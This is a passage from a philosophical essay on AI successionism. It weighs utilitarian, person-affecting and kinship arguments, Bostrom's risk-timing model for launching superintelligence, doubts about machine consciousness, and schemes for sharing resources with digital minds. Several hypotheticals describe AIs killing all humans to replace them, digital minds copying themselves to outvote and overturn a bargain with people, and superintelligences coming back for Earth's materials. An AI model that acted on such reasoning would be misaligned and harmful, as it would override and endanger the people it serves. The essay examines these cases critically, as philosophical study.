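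Course notes titled *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* also point out that someone can decide from an entirely human point of view that humans are not more important. Williams therefore shows that people may prefer their own kind without making a mistake about the universe, but not that they must. Nor does he say how strong the preference may be. A preference that justifies rescuing a human stranger before an AI need not justify torturing a million AIs to spare the stranger a headache.

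### Friends, family and assistants

People also favour those they are close to. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's without thinking that the stranger's child matters less, and governments spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Humans might likewise be entitled to favour other humans over AI successors.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to excuse the oppression of other races and the abuse of animals. They also point out that favoring those we are close to wouldn't exclude every AI, since someone might have much stronger ties to a digital assistant she has talked to every day for twenty years than to a human stranger on another continent.

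Special ties support a preference for particular people, and perhaps particular machines, more than for humanity as a whole. But they weaken the argument from kinship. Even if AIs are our children, they would be the younger ones, and parents don't usually let an older child starve because a younger one is brilliant.

### Worse for whom?

A different defence of humans relies on a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, we have no duty to create the super-beneficiaries, because if nobody builds them, none of them exists to miss out. If creating them would harm people who are already alive, we have a duty not to.

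The person-affecting view favors humans only until digital minds exist, because after that the digital minds can be harmed like anyone else. People who want to rely on the view would have to prevent the creation of super-beneficiaries, which is roughly what the philosopher Nicholas Agar recommends for "posthumans".

Successionists can reply that a strict version of the view has strange results elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom note that it would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. Most people reject that and only give existing people extra weight. That may not be enough, because even if existing people counted ten times as much as possible future minds, a future with a thousand times as much welfare would still count for more.

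The view can also recommend taking enormous risks with humanity, if doing so would help the people now alive.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people already die each day from all causes.

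Suppose the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone faced the same small yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old today. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. At a risk of 96%, people could expect an average of 56 more years, although almost certainly nobody would live to see the weekend.

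The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives. If people valued each year 3% less than the one before, 40 years would be worth about 18 years today and 1,400 would be worth about 33, so the limit would fall to about 44%.

Waiting can also make the launch safer. Suppose the risk is 50% now and research reduces it by a tenth each year. One year's delay gains 5 percentage points of safety. It also brings a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but since the launch would have killed the person half the time anyway, this costs only about 1.25 points. Waiting is worthwhile. When the risk has fallen to about 19%, another year gains slightly less than 2 points and costs about 2, so it is time to launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for research that makes progress at that rate:

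| Risk of killing everyone today | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 20% | 8 months |
| 50% | 9.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years |

Counting only existing people can favour either speed or delay. Old, ill and poor people have the most to gain from speed, since many either won't live through a long delay or have less to lose, while young and comfortable people can wait. If an ordinary treatment for ageing were on its way, waiting even 50 years might be sensible. Bostrom roughly advises moving quickly until AI is capable enough, then pausing for a few months or years before using it fully, because safety researchers will learn fastest with the real system to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

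Counting future generations usually favours more caution. Suppose delaying superintelligence by a century would reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. Nearly everyone now alive would be dead by then, so the delay would leave them much worse off. But if humanity could last another million generations, reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 10,000 generations in expectation, while the delay would last only about four. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly finds that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

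In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, so under Bostrom's model he has more reason than most to hurry. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he leaves out future generations and digital minds. He also acknowledges that people care about more than their own remaining years.

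The model assumes that everyone who survives gets the cure for ageing, a weakness that matters particularly if people become obsolete. Suppose only one survivor in ten gets it, because those who own the AI see no reason to pay for the rest. The average survivor then lives another 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk of death falls from 97% to 77%. That limit is based on the average survivor. Someone who already knows she won't get the cure gains no extra years from the launch, so for her no risk of death is worth taking.

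Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence quickly does not support replacing humans with AIs. His reason for speed is that superintelligence might let people live for centuries, and on a strict person-affecting view, a galaxy full of happy AIs would do nothing to make up for the deaths of existing people.

### A galaxy with nobody in it

Succession would be a disaster on most views if the successors felt nothing. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, but nobody has shown that one would be. A machine could say it was enjoying itself because it had learned from people who say such things.

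One successionist reply is that consciousness may not be necessary for moral status. A machine can have goals and pursue them intelligently, which some philosophers think is enough. But if goals alone were enough, switching off a chess program during a game would wrong it, so defenders of this view have to explain what else is needed.

The other reply is that a small chance of an enormous benefit is worth a lot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that digital minds are conscious, and that if they are, they would get 1,000 times as much welfare as people from the same resources. Their expected welfare would then be 100 times as high as people's. A utilitarian who maximizes expected welfare would give them all the resources, despite a 90% chance that they aren't conscious and wouldn't benefit.

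Making more copies of an AI wouldn't reduce the risk that it feels nothing, because if one copy feels nothing, so do a trillion identical ones. If unconscious machines replaced humans, the mistake would also be hard to correct. People can keep investigating consciousness and change their minds, but unconscious machines left on their own might never notice that anything was missing. The possibility of AI welfare is a good reason to study it and to avoid cruelty in the meantime, but not to do anything irreversible.

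### Three ways to be replaced

It helps to try these views on particular cases.

- **With consent.** Everyone agrees to have no more children. They live out long, comfortable lives and leave the world to conscious and happy AIs.
- **Without consent.** The same AIs kill everyone painlessly one night and then go on to live the same happy lives.
- **Unconscious machines.** People agree to die out as in the first case, but the machines that replace them are brilliant and feel nothing.

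| View | With consent | Without consent | Unconscious machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest total welfare is best | Good | Good | Terrible |
| Only existing people count | Acceptable | Terrible | Acceptable, if nobody alive is worse off |
| We owe loyalty to humanity | A loss, but people may choose it | Terrible | A greater loss |
| AIs are our descendants | Good | Bad, if change must be voluntary | Unclear |

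The utilitarian argument for AI successors is hardest to accept when the AIs kill people to replace them. A simple utilitarian has to approve of the killing if the AIs would be happy and would make better use of the resources people were using. Most people would take this as proof that something besides total happiness matters, such as the wrong done to those who die. A utilitarian can reply that murderous AIs are unlikely to build a happy society, which is true, but the example assumes that they would.

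If humans all died contented and left only unconscious machines behind, nobody would be worse off, so the person-affecting view can't explain why this outcome would be bad. One could reply that people were harmed because they wanted happy successors and didn't get them. This reply helps a little, but it implies that the end of all experience is bad only because some people, without ever knowing it, didn't get the successors they wanted.

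They are also a problem for Sutton, whose stages of the universe depend on design and intelligence, neither of which requires feeling. It is hard to see what there would be to celebrate in successors that felt nothing. If Sutton would not be proud of them either, his argument needs the further premise that our successors will be conscious, and none of his four steps supplies it.

Even the case with consent is complicated, because eight billion people would never all agree. If all but one couple did, their refusal wouldn't justify stopping everyone else from leaving their property to AIs, but the majority's agreement wouldn't justify preventing the couple from having children either. The obvious solution is to leave the couple some room.

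### Leaving some room

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise of that kind on a much larger scale. They compare giving all resources to people, giving all of them to digital super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to people. For a utilitarian, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it might also be more than 90% as good for ordinary people as keeping everything, because total resources would be so large.

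How well people could live on 0.01% of the economy depends on how much the economy grows. If it grew a millionfold, their share would be a hundred times today's world output, enough to make eight billion people very rich. If it grew only a thousandfold, their share would be a tenth of today's output, and many of them would be worse off than today. People would therefore do better to ask for a guaranteed minimum first and then a percentage.

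Moravec proposed that people keep Earth, with machines to support them, while superintelligences expand into the rest of space. One advantage is that people need Earth more than machines do. However, Moravec also expected fierce competition in space, and thought that faster beings there might routinely consume slower ones for their materials. People on Earth would have to hope that the superintelligences never needed materials enough to come back for Earth's.

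Any such bargain also needs rules about copying, or the digital minds could copy themselves until they had enough votes to overturn it. These rules would not be prejudiced against AIs, because we would probably apply the same ones to humans who could reproduce as quickly. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. We would probably require parents to show that they could support their children, and might make people who cloned themselves share one vote among the copies.

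People could also design AIs to want to keep the bargain. Many people dislike the idea of genetically engineering a child's desires, and might feel the same about designing a mind to be content with its share. Shulman and Bostrom answer that an AI's makers have to give it some desires, so there are no natural ones for them to leave alone. This is a reasonable defence of building an AI that respects people and otherwise leads its own life, but a much less comfortable defence of building one that loves being a slave.

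The compromise should also rule out minds that suffer intensely. The methods that could produce extraordinary happiness could also be used to produce misery just as extreme, and utilitarians and their opponents can agree that this would be worth preventing even if people had to give up a great deal to do so.

Leaving room for humans makes sense even for someone who is nearly sure that AIs matter more, because it sacrifices little and would avoid a great loss if that view is wrong. Making this last is difficult because, like any promise to people who have lost their bargaining power, it depends on someone strong enough and willing to keep it.

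### Less capable, or less important

Human obsolescence adds little to most of these arguments. A super-beneficiary's claim depends on how much it can enjoy its life, not on how well it works. On the utilitarian view, a digital mind that only listened to music in ecstasy would have a stronger claim than a superintelligence that designed every chip in the world and felt nothing.

People's usefulness to super-beneficiaries matters to the utilitarian argument only because it gives a utilitarian a reason to keep people fed. Obsolescence removes that reason, but it doesn't show that a person's welfare can be outweighed, which the argument also assumes.

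Some philosophers connect ability directly with moral importance. Shelly Kagan thinks that moral status comes in degrees and depends on mental capacities, so a being with greater capacities might count for more than a person even if it were no happier. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a super-patient. Savulescu, as Grau quotes him, accepts that on a view like this "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". He also thinks there could be a case for creating far superior beings instead of more generations of humans.

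It is hard to accept that more capable beings matter more, because a hospital with one bed should then prefer a physicist to a cleaner, and either of them to Sesha Kittay, who has severe cognitive disabilities. Someone could avoid this by saying that everyone above some level of ability counts equally, but then a superintelligence would count no more than a physicist, and Sesha might be left out altogether.

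If being surpassed were enough to lose one's claim to live, the AIs that replaced humanity would also lose theirs as soon as a better model came out. Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be economic pressure to frequently delete "obsolete" digital minds and run newer ones on the same hardware.
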